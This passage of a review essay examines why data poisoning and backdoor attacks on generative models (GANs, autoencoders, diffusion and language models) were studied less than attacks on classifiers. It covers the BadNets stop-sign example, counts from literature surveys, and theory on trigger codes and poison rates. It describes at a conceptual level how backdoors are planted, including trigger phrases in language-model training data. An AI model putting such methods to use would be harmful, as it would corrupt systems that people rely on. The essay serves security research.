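# Data poisoning of deep generative models, and why it has been studied less than poisoning of classifiers

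## Background: poisoning, classifiers and generators

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Someone who can alter a few of those examples, or add new ones, can therefore change what the model does without touching the model itself. Most research on these attacks has concerned classifiers, which assign a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email or "stop sign" to a photograph. Generative models, which produce new pictures, text or sound, also learn from data, but researchers began studying poisoning attacks on them later.

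Attackers can exploit the way developers gather training data. Developers of large generative models commonly scrape it from a wide range of internet sources, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can inspect every item at that volume. It adds that a large neural network can memorise a few odd examples while performing normally on everything else, so a planted behaviour can lie dormant.

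### Attacks on training and attacks on the finished model

An evasion attack happens after training. The attacker crafts an input that exploits an error in an honestly trained model, such as a photograph of a panda with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels as "gibbon". The attack does not change the model. Poisoning happens earlier, and its effect lasts longer because the error becomes part of the model's parameters and is present in every copy.

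How much access the attacker needs depends on the kind of poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim then trains the model as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure, for example the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and hands over the finished model. A stranger who posts pictures on a website might manage data poisoning, but model poisoning requires someone who runs the training, such as a contractor, or who uploads a ready-made model for others to download. Many papers call both "poisoning". Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that this makes it easy to misjudge how serious an attack is.

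Attackers also have different goals, and some want to make the model perform worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which Nelson and colleagues targeted a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from ordinary mail. The filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked more legitimate messages. Measuring the model's accuracy is usually enough to reveal this kind of damage.

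A targeted attack is narrower, changing the model's answer only on a few inputs that the attacker picked beforehand. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is deployed, because the attack works without altering those inputs.

A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern in a picture, a word in a sentence or a particular input value. The attacker first alters the training data and then the input to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, no other class of attack in the literature needs control at both stages.

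The attacker may alter the inputs, the labels or both. If every altered example still looks correctly labelled (or captioned, for a captioned picture) to a person, researchers call the attack clean-label. This is often the realistic case. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malicious software, but antivirus tools then label it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

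### A worked example: the stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted a backdoor in a road-sign classifier. They started from 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, each with a box around the sign and a label: stop sign, speed-limit sign or warning sign. They made copies of some stop-sign photographs and added a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, to the bottom of the sign. The image was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, depending on the experiment. They labelled the altered copies as speed-limit signs, added them to the training set and trained a standard sign detector on the combined set.

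Training adjusts the network towards giving the label attached to each photograph. To fit the whole set, the network has to answer "stop" for a plain stop sign and "speed limit" for one with the sticker, so it learns to detect the sticker as well as the sign. Gu and colleagues observed this in a variant of the attack that gave signs with the sticker a random wrong label. Three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture.

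The attacker then has to put a sticker on a real sign. The three networks misread between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on unmarked photographs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Someone who checked only the average accuracy on clean photographs would probably have accepted the model. Checking each class separately might have raised suspicion, since accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the network backdoored with the bomb sticker. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

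This example illustrates two standard measures. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears, which was 90.3% to 94.2% here. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. With a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, the network gave the false answer on at least 99.9% of marked images for each of the 90 possible pairs of a true digit and a false one.

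*BadNets* falls between data poisoning and model poisoning. The attack corrupts the training data, but Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the training for a customer and can change any part of it. In some of the digit experiments, they adjusted the training settings to make the attack work. The results therefore do not directly show what an outsider could do by poisoning the data alone.

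The stop sign example also shows how a backdoor differs from evasion. Other researchers had already designed stickers that make a network trained without tampering misread a stop sign, but they had to find a pattern that exploited the network's existing flaws. An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose the mark, and can make it inconspicuous.

### Labels and distributions

A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. In the road-sign example, x is a photograph, and the classifier outputs a few probabilities, the largest of which decides the label. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that they "learn only a decision boundary" (Vassilev et al.), such as the one between stop signs and speed-limit signs. They don't need to learn what a typical photograph looks like.

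A generative model learns p(x), the distribution of the photographs, and draws new samples from it. A conditional model also takes an input from the user, such as a text prompt, a class label or another picture. If the input is a prompt, the model learns p(x|prompt) instead. An unconditional model receives only random noise. A generator's output is also far larger than a label. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and an attacker could want to change any of them.

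In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) write that the distribution of a generator's samples should approximate that of its training data, which should in turn approximate that of the real world. Data poisoning makes the training data differ from the real world, so a generator may match its training data perfectly and still produce the output the attacker wanted.

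### Four kinds of generator

Where an attacker can interfere with a model depends on its inputs during training and use, and these inputs differ considerably among generators.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, into a sample. The discriminator receives both real training examples and the generator's samples, and outputs a probability that each one is real. If G is the generator and D is the discriminator, the training objective is the average of log D(x) over real examples x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random codes z. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise this quantity and adjusting the generator to lower it. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, compares the generator to counterfeiters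 and the discriminator to police. After training, the developer can discard the discriminator and produce samples by giving the generator new latent codes. The generator never receives the training data directly, so poison can affect it only through the discriminator.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses each training example into a distribution of latent codes and a decoder that rebuilds the example from a code drawn from that distribution. The loss adds the reconstruction error to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's codes stray from a standard normal distribution. Penalizing this divergence keeps the codes close to the standard normal, so a user can draw a random code from it and decode that code into something plausible. The model therefore takes examples as input during training but usually takes random codes during use.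 Some applications keep the encoder and give it a picture to reconstruct, and an attacker can put a visible mark on that picture.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to its training examples in varying amounts. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, and *Generative Models* (2026) treats it as an extension of the VAE with many noisy latent stages in place of one code. A text-to-image diffusion model generates pictures from noise and the user's prompt. It trains on captioned pictures, so an attacker can tamper with the picture, the caption or the match between them.

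An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It factors the probability of a text into a product, p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …, and learns to predict each token from those before it. The actual next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so this stage needs no human labels. Developers then usually train the model further on smaller sets of example answers written by people, and on people's comparisons of one answer with another. An attacker could poison the data used at any of these stages. To respond to a prompt, the model draws a next token, appends it and repeats. Each step is much like classification, with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so language models don't fit neatly into either category, classifier or generator. The earliest poisoning attacks on them aimed to make the model misclassify a sentence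 when the attacker inserted a meaningless string such as "cf".

Whether a backdoor is practical depends on who controls the model's input during use. The owner of a road-sign classifier cannot control what people stick on signs, and a chatbot's owner cannot control what people type. But an unconditional image generator takes only random noise as input, and that noise usually comes from the operator's own computer. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) criticises earlier backdoors in diffusion models because most of them assumed an attacker who controls the noise.

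### Measuring success on a generator

Fendley and colleagues argue that the vocabulary of poisoning, which researchers developed for classifiers, does not fully fit generators. Attack success rate is one example. For a classifier, researchers check whether the predicted label matches the one the attacker wanted. For a language model, the attacker may want a particular word in the output, which is as easy to check, or may want the model to insult the user, which requires someone to decide what counts as an insult. Two papers with different judges can therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

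A backdoored model should behave normally when the trigger is absent. For a classifier, researchers can check this by measuring accuracy on clean data. Generated pictures have no correct answer, so researchers usually report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced for evaluating GANs. FID runs generated pictures and a reference set through an existing image classifier called Inception, then compares the mean and covariance of the features computed for each set. A lower score means a closer match. Because FID describes the overall statistics of a large batch, it can be used to detect general damage, but a good score on ordinary samples is no evidence of what the model produces when the trigger appears.

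### The gap

In 2021 Sun and colleagues observed that researchers had done much work on poisoning discriminative models and very little on poisoning GANs and VAEs. Attacks on other generators have followed. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists several on diffusion models with and without prompts, though *TEMPO-Diffusion* still calls the security of such models "relatively under-explored". The 2021 observation does not establish how large the gap was, how much of it remains, why researchers neglected generators for so long, or whether poisoning a generator is fundamentally different from poisoning a classifier.

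## Literature reviews: how large the gap is and why it arose

Measuring the gap means comparing reviews that each cover a different kind of model. The reviews also differ in their search methods, cutoff dates and definitions of poisoning, so their numbers show roughly how large the gap was but do not give a ratio.

### Reviews of classifiers

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning from about 15 years of research. They categorised about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences, all from computer vision. They write that "the vast majority" of the poisoning literature concerns image classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also mention newer work on audio, text and models that learn without labels.

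Sun and colleagues credit the first poisoning attack to Biggio and colleagues, who attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that places the widest possible margin between two classes, in 2012. Cinà and colleagues start the history earlier, with work in cybersecurity, and Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter in 2008. The subject therefore began before 2012, which better marks when it started to attract many researchers.

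### Reviews of GANs and autoencoders

In 2021 Sun and colleagues found 16 papers on attacks against GANs and VAEs, two of which were about poisoning. Seven were about evasion, one was about copying a model, and six were about membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

Only one of those two is data poisoning in the strict sense. Ding and colleagues altered pairs of training pictures, but Salem and colleagues changed the loss function, which requires control of training. Neither team tested the simplest attack, adding bad examples to a training set that the attacker cannot otherwise change. Sun and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied this attack on a deep generative model. They expected the added examples to mislead the model, but said experiments would have to confirm this.

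Researchers had published little on the security of generators in general, and only one in eight of those papers was about poisoning. To judge whether that share is unusual, one would need the same breakdown for attacks on classifiers, gathered with the same search.

Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, systematically searched for papers on attacks on unsupervised learning, in which models learn from unlabeled data. To design their query, they listed 13 relevant papers and checked how many of them each version of the query found in four research databases. One version found 85% of the list but returned 121,004 papers, too many to screen, so they chose one that found 46% and returned 2,704. They then checked the references of the papers they kept, and the later papers that cited them, in two rounds that ended in August 2022. After removing duplicates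 and screening for relevance and quality, they kept 86 of 9,129 candidates.

The query included the word "poisoning" but not "backdoor" or "trojan", which many authors prefer. It named GANs and autoencoders but not diffusion models or language models. Following references turned up some of the papers the query missed, such as the one by Ding and colleagues, which has "Trojan" in its title and is among the 86. The count may still be too low.

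Of the 86 papers, 42 concerned GANs. Mohus and Li report that 14% of these covered poisoning and 79% privacy, but neither percentage is a count of original attacks.

Fourteen per cent of 42 papers is six. One is a survey by Sun and colleagues, which describes other people's attacks. Mohus and Li give a separate figure of 12% for attacks on GANs during training, which corresponds to five papers and excludes the survey. Another of the six, *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Nets* by Zhang and colleagues, seems to use a GAN to make poison for a different model, and Mohus and Li also list it among papers that train classifiers on generated samples. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data.

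Excluding these two, four papers describe poisoning a GAN. Sun and colleagues had already found two of the four, so the later search added only two. Rawat and colleagues studied backdoors in GANs and defences against them, and Jin and Li studied backdoors in GANs that several parties train together to make medical images.

The privacy figure corresponds to 33 papers, but 19 of them propose or discuss protections without describing a specific attack. The other 14 cover attacks that extract information from a GAN. Among papers on attacks, then, 14 concern privacy and six concern poisoning, or 13 and four without the survey and the paper by Zhang and colleagues. This difference is much smaller than the one between 79% and 14%.

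The table below compares GANs with other models by number of papers. The numbers are converted from the percentages that Mohus and Li published. A paper can appear in more than one column, and a paper that only proposes protections appears in none.

| Kind of model | Papers | Poisoning | Extracting private information | Altering the finished model's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 42 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
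| Autoencoders | 25 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Clustering | 10 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Clustering groups similar examples and, like a basic GAN, needs no labels. Six of the ten papers on clustering cover poisoning, so the lack of labels did not in itself discourage researchers. The autoencoder row includes both generators and other models. For example, one of its four poisoning papers is about software that detects network intrusions.

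### Reviews of language models

Early attacks on language models also concentrated on classification. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 attacks and the task each one targets. Twenty target text classification, and six target systems that produce text, through translation, dialogue or next-word prediction. Four attacks target both, so only two concern generation alone. The imbalance is even greater among the 17 defences listed, of which 16 apply to classification and only one applies to translation and dialogue.

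The review of language-model poisoning by Fendley and colleagues is larger and more recent. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for work published since 2018. Each paper's title or abstract had to include a term about poisoning (such as "backdoor"), one about language models (such as "GPT" or "BERT") and one about training (such as "fine-tune"). They screened the results by hand, kept 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each.

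One of those traits was the model's original training task, but Fendley and colleagues did not publish separate counts of attacks on classification and generation. They say only that many of the papers demonstrate poisoning on sentiment analysis and classification, and that 26 involve "unique tasks" such as writing computer code or answering questions about pictures. The 26 are not a reliable count of attacks on generation, because models that answer questions about pictures often choose from a fixed list of answers, which is a form of classification. The review also discusses attacks on generated text under other headings, such as one that makes a summarising model add propaganda.

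The 65 papers also include some on BERT, a language model from 2018 that is mostly used to label or classify text rather than write it. Several others concern text-to-image models, so adding the 65 to a count of attacks on image generators would count some papers twice.

More recent surveys describe a larger literature but do not measure its size. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), "numerous studies" have shown that instruction tuning, a later stage of training that uses example instructions and answers, is vulnerable to poisoning.

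The vocabulary has changed more slowly. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, an August 2026 survey of language models that also accept images, introduces data poisoning by describing attackers who flip labels to damage performance, or who plant a backdoor while preserving accuracy on clean data. The ten attack papers it cites there date from 2012 to 2021. This shows that the classifier remains the standard example even in writing about generative models, though it is weak evidence of how many attacks on generators exist.

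### Why the counts give no exact ratio

By 2022 the reviews had found about 45 attacks on image classifiers and similar vision models, and four poisoning papers on GANs. The ratio is roughly ten to one, but the counts are not directly comparable. Cinà and colleagues counted attack methods over 15 years. Mohus and Li counted papers, which can each contain several methods, and GANs had existed for only eight years. Neither count includes most of the work on text.

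Authors also divide the field differently. In their 2025 taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues separate "predictive AI", largely classifiers, from "generative AI". For predictive AI, poisoning is one of the main classes of attack, with separate entries for attacks on overall performance, targeted attacks, backdoors and model poisoning. For generative AI, they place poisoning under supply-chain attacks and divide it into data poisoning and model poisoning. They thus group poisoning attacks on predictive AI mainly by the attacker's goal, and those on generative AI by what the attacker can tamper with. A language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative is hard to place in this scheme, and many of the attacks that Fendley and colleagues collected target such models.

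Another problem is that "generative poisoning" can refer to attacks in which the generator is not the victim. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the attacker uses a diffusion model to carry a backdoor into a classifier. The model's pictures look correct and match the user's prompts, but those of one chosen class contain a hidden trigger. If a developer adds these pictures to a classifier's training set, the classifier learns the backdoor. The attacker tampers with the generator, but the attack's success depends on the classifier's behavior.

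A generator can also serve only as a tool for making poison. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which researchers used ChatGPT to reword sentences in a training set, so that the new wording acted as the trigger. The paper by Zhang and colleagues, which Mohus and Li included among attacks on GANs, also seems to use a generator this way. *TEMPO-Diffusion* is a mixed case because it plants backdoors in diffusion models and also measures their effect on classifiers trained with the generated pictures. A search for "poisoning" together with "generative" will find all of these papers, so counting its results overestimates how much work treats the generator as the victim.

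### An earlier start

Sheng and colleagues tentatively suggested a reason for the imbalance in language research. Most other explanations are inferences from dates, counts and how the attacks work. Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they chose their topics.

The simplest explanation is that work on classifiers started earlier. Biggio and colleagues poisoned a classifier in 2012, two years before GANs existed. But Fendley and colleagues date the first poisoning of a deep neural network to the stop-sign experiment of 2017, and the earliest poisoning of a GAN in either review of generators is from 2019. Evasion attacks took about as long to spread from deep classifiers to generators. Goodfellow and colleagues described a way to fool deep classifiers in 2014, and Tabacof and colleagues attacked VAEs in 2016. The delay before generators were poisoned was therefore fairly ordinary, and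 researchers had been working on the problem for only two years when Sun and colleagues made their count.

Researchers also tend to extend methods they already have. In 2013 and 2014, Biggio and colleagues wrote three of the six papers on poisoning clustering that Mohus and Li found. They extended existing poisoning methods to clustering, another kind of unsupervised learning, when generators such as GANs were only just appearing.

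Poisoning research's late start explains the low number of papers in 2021 better than it explains the slow growth afterwards. Research on privacy attacks against GANs began in 2017 with work by Hayes and colleagues and reached 13 papers by August 2022, about two and a half a year. Research on poisoning GANs reached four papers in roughly three years, a little more than one a year. These numbers are small, but poisoning seems to have attracted less interest even after allowing for its later start.

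### Few generators in public use

Another inference is that poisoning a generator seemed unimportant while few people relied on one, whereas a poisoned road-sign classifier had an obvious potential victim from the start. More people began relying on generators in 2022, when the public gained access to the image generator Stable Diffusion and the chatbot ChatGPT.

The dates of later papers fit this explanation. In their discussion of newer tasks, Fendley and colleagues describe 15 poisoning papers on subjects such as code, pictures and toxic chatbots, all dated 2022 or later. Elsewhere, their review includes some exceptions, such as Schuster and colleagues' 2021 attack on code completion. But the timing cannot isolate the effect of public use, because generators also became more capable during those years and researchers could download good ones for free.

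Some text-producing systems, such as search query completion and online translation, were in wide use much earlier. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users in 2016, and Cinà and colleagues cite it as evidence that poisoning already happens in practice. Researchers therefore already had some deployed generators they could study.

Research on poisoning classifiers was not always realistic either. Cinà and colleagues complain that some attacks assume an attacker who controls almost the entire training set, and that others optimise the poison for the same test images the researchers then use to measure success. Since researchers studied these attacks anyway, the lack of a realistic victim is unlikely to have been the only reason they studied generators less.

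### The cost of training

Poisoning experiments are expensive because the researcher has to train a model on the altered data. The cost is greatest when the attacker uses optimisation to find the most damaging poison. Cinà and colleagues describe this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation problem inside another. If the attacker simply wants to damage the model's overall performance, the problem is to choose the changes δ to the poisoned examples so as to

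maximise L(V, θ\*), where θ\* = the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ D_p(δ), θ).

D is the clean training data, D_p(δ) is the poisoned data, and θ denotes the model's parameters. In the inner problem, ordinary training finds the parameters θ\* that best fit both sets. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to maximize the trained model's error L on clean validation data V. The two problems are difficult to separate because any change to δ changes the trained model.

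To solve this with gradients, the attacker has to invert the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every parameter. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the memory grows with the square. For a model with a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries. Cinà and colleagues conclude that even with known shortcuts, the method is too demanding for modern networks with millions of parameters.

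The computation needed to optimise an attack is an obstacle for large classifiers as well as large generators, and many attacks require no optimisation. In the stop-sign attack, researchers chose a sticker as the trigger by hand and changed the labels, without solving an optimisation problem. This obstacle could explain why there are few optimised attacks on generators, but not why there were so few simple ones.

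The computation required for ordinary training may have mattered more. A team that studies poisoning needs a new training run for each trigger and each poison rate it compares, while a team that studies evasion or membership inference can often attack one finished model many times. Whether this difference decided what people studied depends partly on how much training the privacy researchers did.

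Membership-inference studies were plentiful, even though they also require trained generators. Sun and colleagues describe a method by Stadler and colleagues in which the attacker trains stand-in generators on many data sets, half of which contain the record in question, and then trains a classifier to tell from the generated samples whether the record was present. This could easily take as many training runs as a poisoning experiment.

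Research on protecting privacy also required expensive training. In the review by Mohus and Li, 27 of the 42 papers on GANs cover differential privacy as a defence, which mathematically limits how much any single record can influence the trained model. Developers usually enforce the limit by adding noise during training, and Mohus and Li report that such protections increase the computation required. Many research groups were evidently able and willing to train GANs, so the cost of training alone cannot explain the gap. Cost may have had more influence on work with today's largest language models, which few universities can afford to train from scratch.

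### Privacy as the more obvious worry

Sun and colleagues point out that a generator's samples reveal patterns in its training data because they are meant to resemble it. They conclude that generators are particularly vulnerable to privacy attacks such as membership inference. This is their opinion about the models' weaknesses, and it is an inference that those weaknesses also determined what researchers chose to study.

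This inference is plausible for GANs. One use of a GAN is to let a hospital, for example, publish artificial patient records in place of real ones. If an attacker can work out from the artificial records who was a patient, the GAN has failed at that purpose. Many of the differential privacy papers that Mohus and Li collected address this kind of sharing. A researcher interested in the security of GANs would naturally have started with privacy.

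Concern about privacy can account for what researchers studied in GANs, but it does not explain why poisoning was uncommon in work on both GANs and autoencoders. Only a fifth of the papers about autoencoders concerned privacy, compared with 79% for GANs. If privacy had drawn researchers away from poisoning, poisoning should have had a much larger share of the autoencoder papers. Its share was 16%, compared with 14% for GANs. Most researchers who worked on autoencoders studied altered inputs instead.

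It may matter more that attacks on privacy and attacks with altered inputs both usually target a finished model. Mohus and Li classify 88% of the GAN papers and 92% of the autoencoder papers as concerned with models in use. Half of the clustering papers concern training, which suggests that the focus on finished models was a habit of research on GANs and autoencoders and not a feature of unsupervised learning in general.

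### Poison that is easier to make and score

Sheng and colleagues wrote that most backdoor research on language concerned text classification, possibly because poisoned examples are easier to produce for that task and the attacker can use an existing category as the target output. They did not test this explanation.

To plant a backdoor in a classifier that sorts film reviews, an attacker inserts the trigger word into some negative reviews and changes their label to "positive". A few lines of code can do this to thousands of reviews. For a translation system, the attacker has to supply a whole translated sentence for every poisoned example, and it should read naturally enough to escape notice. Sun and colleagues write that researchers originally designed the known attacks for discriminative models and have to revise them for GANs and VAEs, which have different architectures and training methods.

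Classifiers are also easier to score, since success on free-form text is often a matter of judgement, though Sheng and colleagues do not give this as a reason for the gap. Classification also had more standard data sets for testing attacks. Sheng and colleagues list 15 for text classification, four for translation and one for next-word prediction. The larger number could be a result of the attention classification received as well as a cause of it.

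The popularity of membership inference fits the idea that researchers prefer attacks they can score easily. The attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data, so researchers can measure success on a generator with the same accuracy figures as on a classifier. An attack that changes the content of generated pictures has no such standard test.

Sheng and colleagues' argument is weaker for attacks with a fixed target, such as making a generator produce one particular picture or insert one particular word, because a program can check for either. Salem and colleagues trained their backdoored autoencoder to return a chosen picture whenever the trigger appeared. The poison could also be easy to make. Ding and colleagues only had to paste traffic lights into pairs of road pictures. Both papers appeared by 2020, so easy experiments on generators were possible by then. The argument is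 more convincing for attacks on free-form text, where the attacker has to write a new answer for each example, than for the simplest backdoors in image generators.

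## Theory: what poison does to a model that learns a distribution

Poison acts differently on classifiers and generators, which may help explain, along with habit, cost and convenience, why researchers have poisoned so many more classifiers. A small amount of poison can move the boundary a classifier learns, but a generator learns the distribution of its training data, and the poison makes up only a small part of that data.

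### One example near the boundary

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved an early version of the bilevel, or two-level, problem that Cinà and colleagues describe, using a single poisoned example. The victim trains a support vector machine on a set D of pictures, each labelled +1 or −1. The attacker adds a picture x_c with a false label y_c and adjusts the picture to

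maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)), where f = the classifier trained on D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}.

The pairs (xₖ, yₖ) are clean validation examples that the attacker has collected. The classifier gives each picture xₖ a score f(xₖ), whose sign decides the label, so the product yₖ f(xₖ) is positive when the predicted label is right. An example adds nothing to the sum once this product reaches 1, and adds more the further the product falls below 1. The poisoned picture x_c affects the sum only by changing f, which the victim trains on data that includes x_c.

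Biggio and colleagues copied a picture from the class under attack and flipped the copy's label. They then changed its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest, and updated the classifier after every step. They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training pictures. In the runs they show, one poisoned picture raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping a label without changing the pixels raised the error rate less.

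The damage is large partly because a label depends only on the sign of the score. If a picture's score drops from 0.05 to −0.05, the score has barely changed but the label is now wrong, and the same can happen to every other picture near the boundary. Support vector machines are particularly vulnerable because examples far from the boundary have no influence on where it lies, so one well-placed example can move it a lot.

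The attacker in this experiment knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. The one poisoned picture also made up about 1% of the training set, a much larger share than it would in a modern data set.

This kind of leverage does not require a boundary between classes. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) applies the same two-level problem to a regression model, which predicts a number. The attack more than doubled the validation error, although the attacker could change the training data by no more than 3% of the magnitude of the values to be predicted. A simple regression model fits one function to all the data, so altered examples also affect its predictions for unaltered ones.

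The attacker can also aim for a particular mistake. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey, explains that the attacker then minimises the loss on the labels they want, instead of maximising the loss on the correct ones.

### A generator reproduces poison in proportion

The same two levels can describe an attack on a generator. The victim fits the generator to clean and poisoned data together, and the attacker tries to raise the probability of some chosen output. For an ideal generator with no input except noise, the victim's part of the problem has a simple solution. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, point out that after training on n clean and p poisoned samples, the generator should produce

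n/(n+p) · P_data + p/(n+p) · P_target,

where P_data is the distribution of the clean data and P_target is the distribution of the poison. This mixture is simply the distribution of the training set. Unlike the attacker of a support vector machine, the attacker here gains no leverage by placing the poison cleverly. If 1% of the training pictures are poisoned, 1% of the generated pictures will be too.

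A backdoor aims to produce the target on demand and behave normally the rest of the time, but the mixture makes these two aims conflict. If anyone would recognise a poisoned picture, and an inspector looks at m samples from a generator with poison rate q, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − q)^m. The table gives the results for 1,000 samples.

| Poison rate | Bad pictures expected in 1,000 | Chance that the inspector sees none | Average number of samples per bad picture |
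|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 10,000 |

The attacker and the inspector draw samples from the same distribution, so the attacker cannot make the target common in their own samples but rare in the inspector's. If the target makes up 1% of samples, the inspector almost certainly finds it. If it makes up 0.01%, the inspector usually misses it, but the attacker needs 10,000 samples on average to get one.

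Real training was even less favourable to the attacker. Rawat and colleagues needed a poison rate of at least 10% before the model reproduced the target reasonably well, and at that level the poison was conspicuous and made training unstable. An ideal generator would reproduce even very rare examples as often as they appear in the training data, but a real GAN may leave out whole kinds of picture, a failure called mode collapse.

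The conflict matters less to an attacker who doesn't care when the target appears. If 0.01% of a model's outputs are the target, a service that generates a million pictures a day would produce about 100 of them daily, yet an inspection of 1,000 samples would probably find none. Rawat and colleagues argue that even the possibility of offensive output could lead a company to withdraw a model.

An attacker might also want to change proportions, so that no single picture looks wrong. Suppose half the people in the clean pictures are men, and the attacker adds enough pictures of men to make up 5% of the training set. An ideal generator would then produce 52.5% men. In a sample of 1,000 pictures, an ideal generator trained only on the clean pictures would be off by at least 2.5 percentage points about one time in nine by chance, so the inspector would have little reason to suspect poisoning. Under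 the mixture argument, conspicuous targets are therefore difficult to achieve, but subtle bias is still possible.

### The missing input

A backdoor in a classifier avoids this conflict because the attacker can decide when the trigger appears. In the stop-sign attack, for example, each poisoned record paired the sticker with a false label.

An unconditional GAN has no equivalent record, because its training set contains only pictures and the training program draws its inputs, the latent codes, at random. The real pictures enter the GAN's objective only through the average of log D(x), where D(x) is the discriminator's score for a real picture x, and that term contains no latent code. Poisoned pictures can therefore teach the generator to produce the target, but they cannot determine which code will produce it.

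Suppose a trained generator produces the attacker's picture from codes near some point a, and we rotate every code about the origin before giving it to the generator. The codes come from a standard normal distribution, which a rotation doesn't change, so the generator still produces the same distribution of pictures and has the same loss. But the attacker's picture now comes from codes near a different point. The training data doesn't favor either arrangement, so which one training produces depends on things like the network's random starting values. An attacker with a copy of the finished model could search for the right code, but would still have to get the victim to use it.

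The same applies to an unconditional diffusion model, whose starting noise is not part of the training set either. An autoencoder that reconstructs pictures does have an input the attacker can mark, but in ordinary training that input is also the correct output. An autoencoder trained on a marked picture therefore learns to return the marked picture, not some other target. This may be why Salem and colleagues changed the loss function when they backdoored an autoencoder.

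Rawat and colleagues also assumed an attacker who controls training and can therefore link a chosen code to a chosen picture. They proved that if the target picture never resembles normal output, a perfectly stealthy backdoor requires trigger codes that have zero probability under normal sampling. An attacker can meet this requirement by choosing a single point as the trigger, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point.

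Perfect stealth is still impossible if the trigger lies among the normal codes and the network is continuous. The output can't jump from a normal picture to a very different target, so some codes near the trigger must produce something abnormal. But the chance of drawing one of them may be tiny. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a code with d components in which abnormal pictures appear only when every component is positive. This happens with probability 2^−d, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for d = 128, which is too rare for an inspector to find by random sampling. An attacker who controls training can therefore get the target easily while making it very unlikely that others see it.

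Conditional generators allow the same separation through data poisoning alone. They learn a distribution for each input c, and an ideal one produces the target with probability p_c/(n_c + p_c), where n_c and p_c count only the clean and poisoned examples with that input. Suppose 100 of a million captioned pictures are poisoned, an overall rate of 0.01%, and the poisoned captions all contain an unusual word. If no clean caption contains the word, an ideal model produces the target every time a user types the word, and an inspector who uses ordinary prompts never sees the target. If 900 clean captions contain it, the probability falls to 10%. Attacks on text-to-image models exploit this by concentrating poison on one prompt.

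A class label works the same way as a prompt. In image-to-image translation, each training record contains a source image and the desired result, so an attacker can mark the source and alter the result. Ordinary text also provides such pairs for an autoregressive language model, since the input for each token is the tokens before it. An attacker can write a document in which a trigger phrase comes just before the text they want the model to produce.

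The missing input therefore hinders only attacks on unconditional generators. It gives a technical reason why early GANs attracted few backdoor attacks through data alone. It does not explain why so few people tried simply to damage or bias a GAN's output, since those attacks need no trigger.

### Scoring open-ended output

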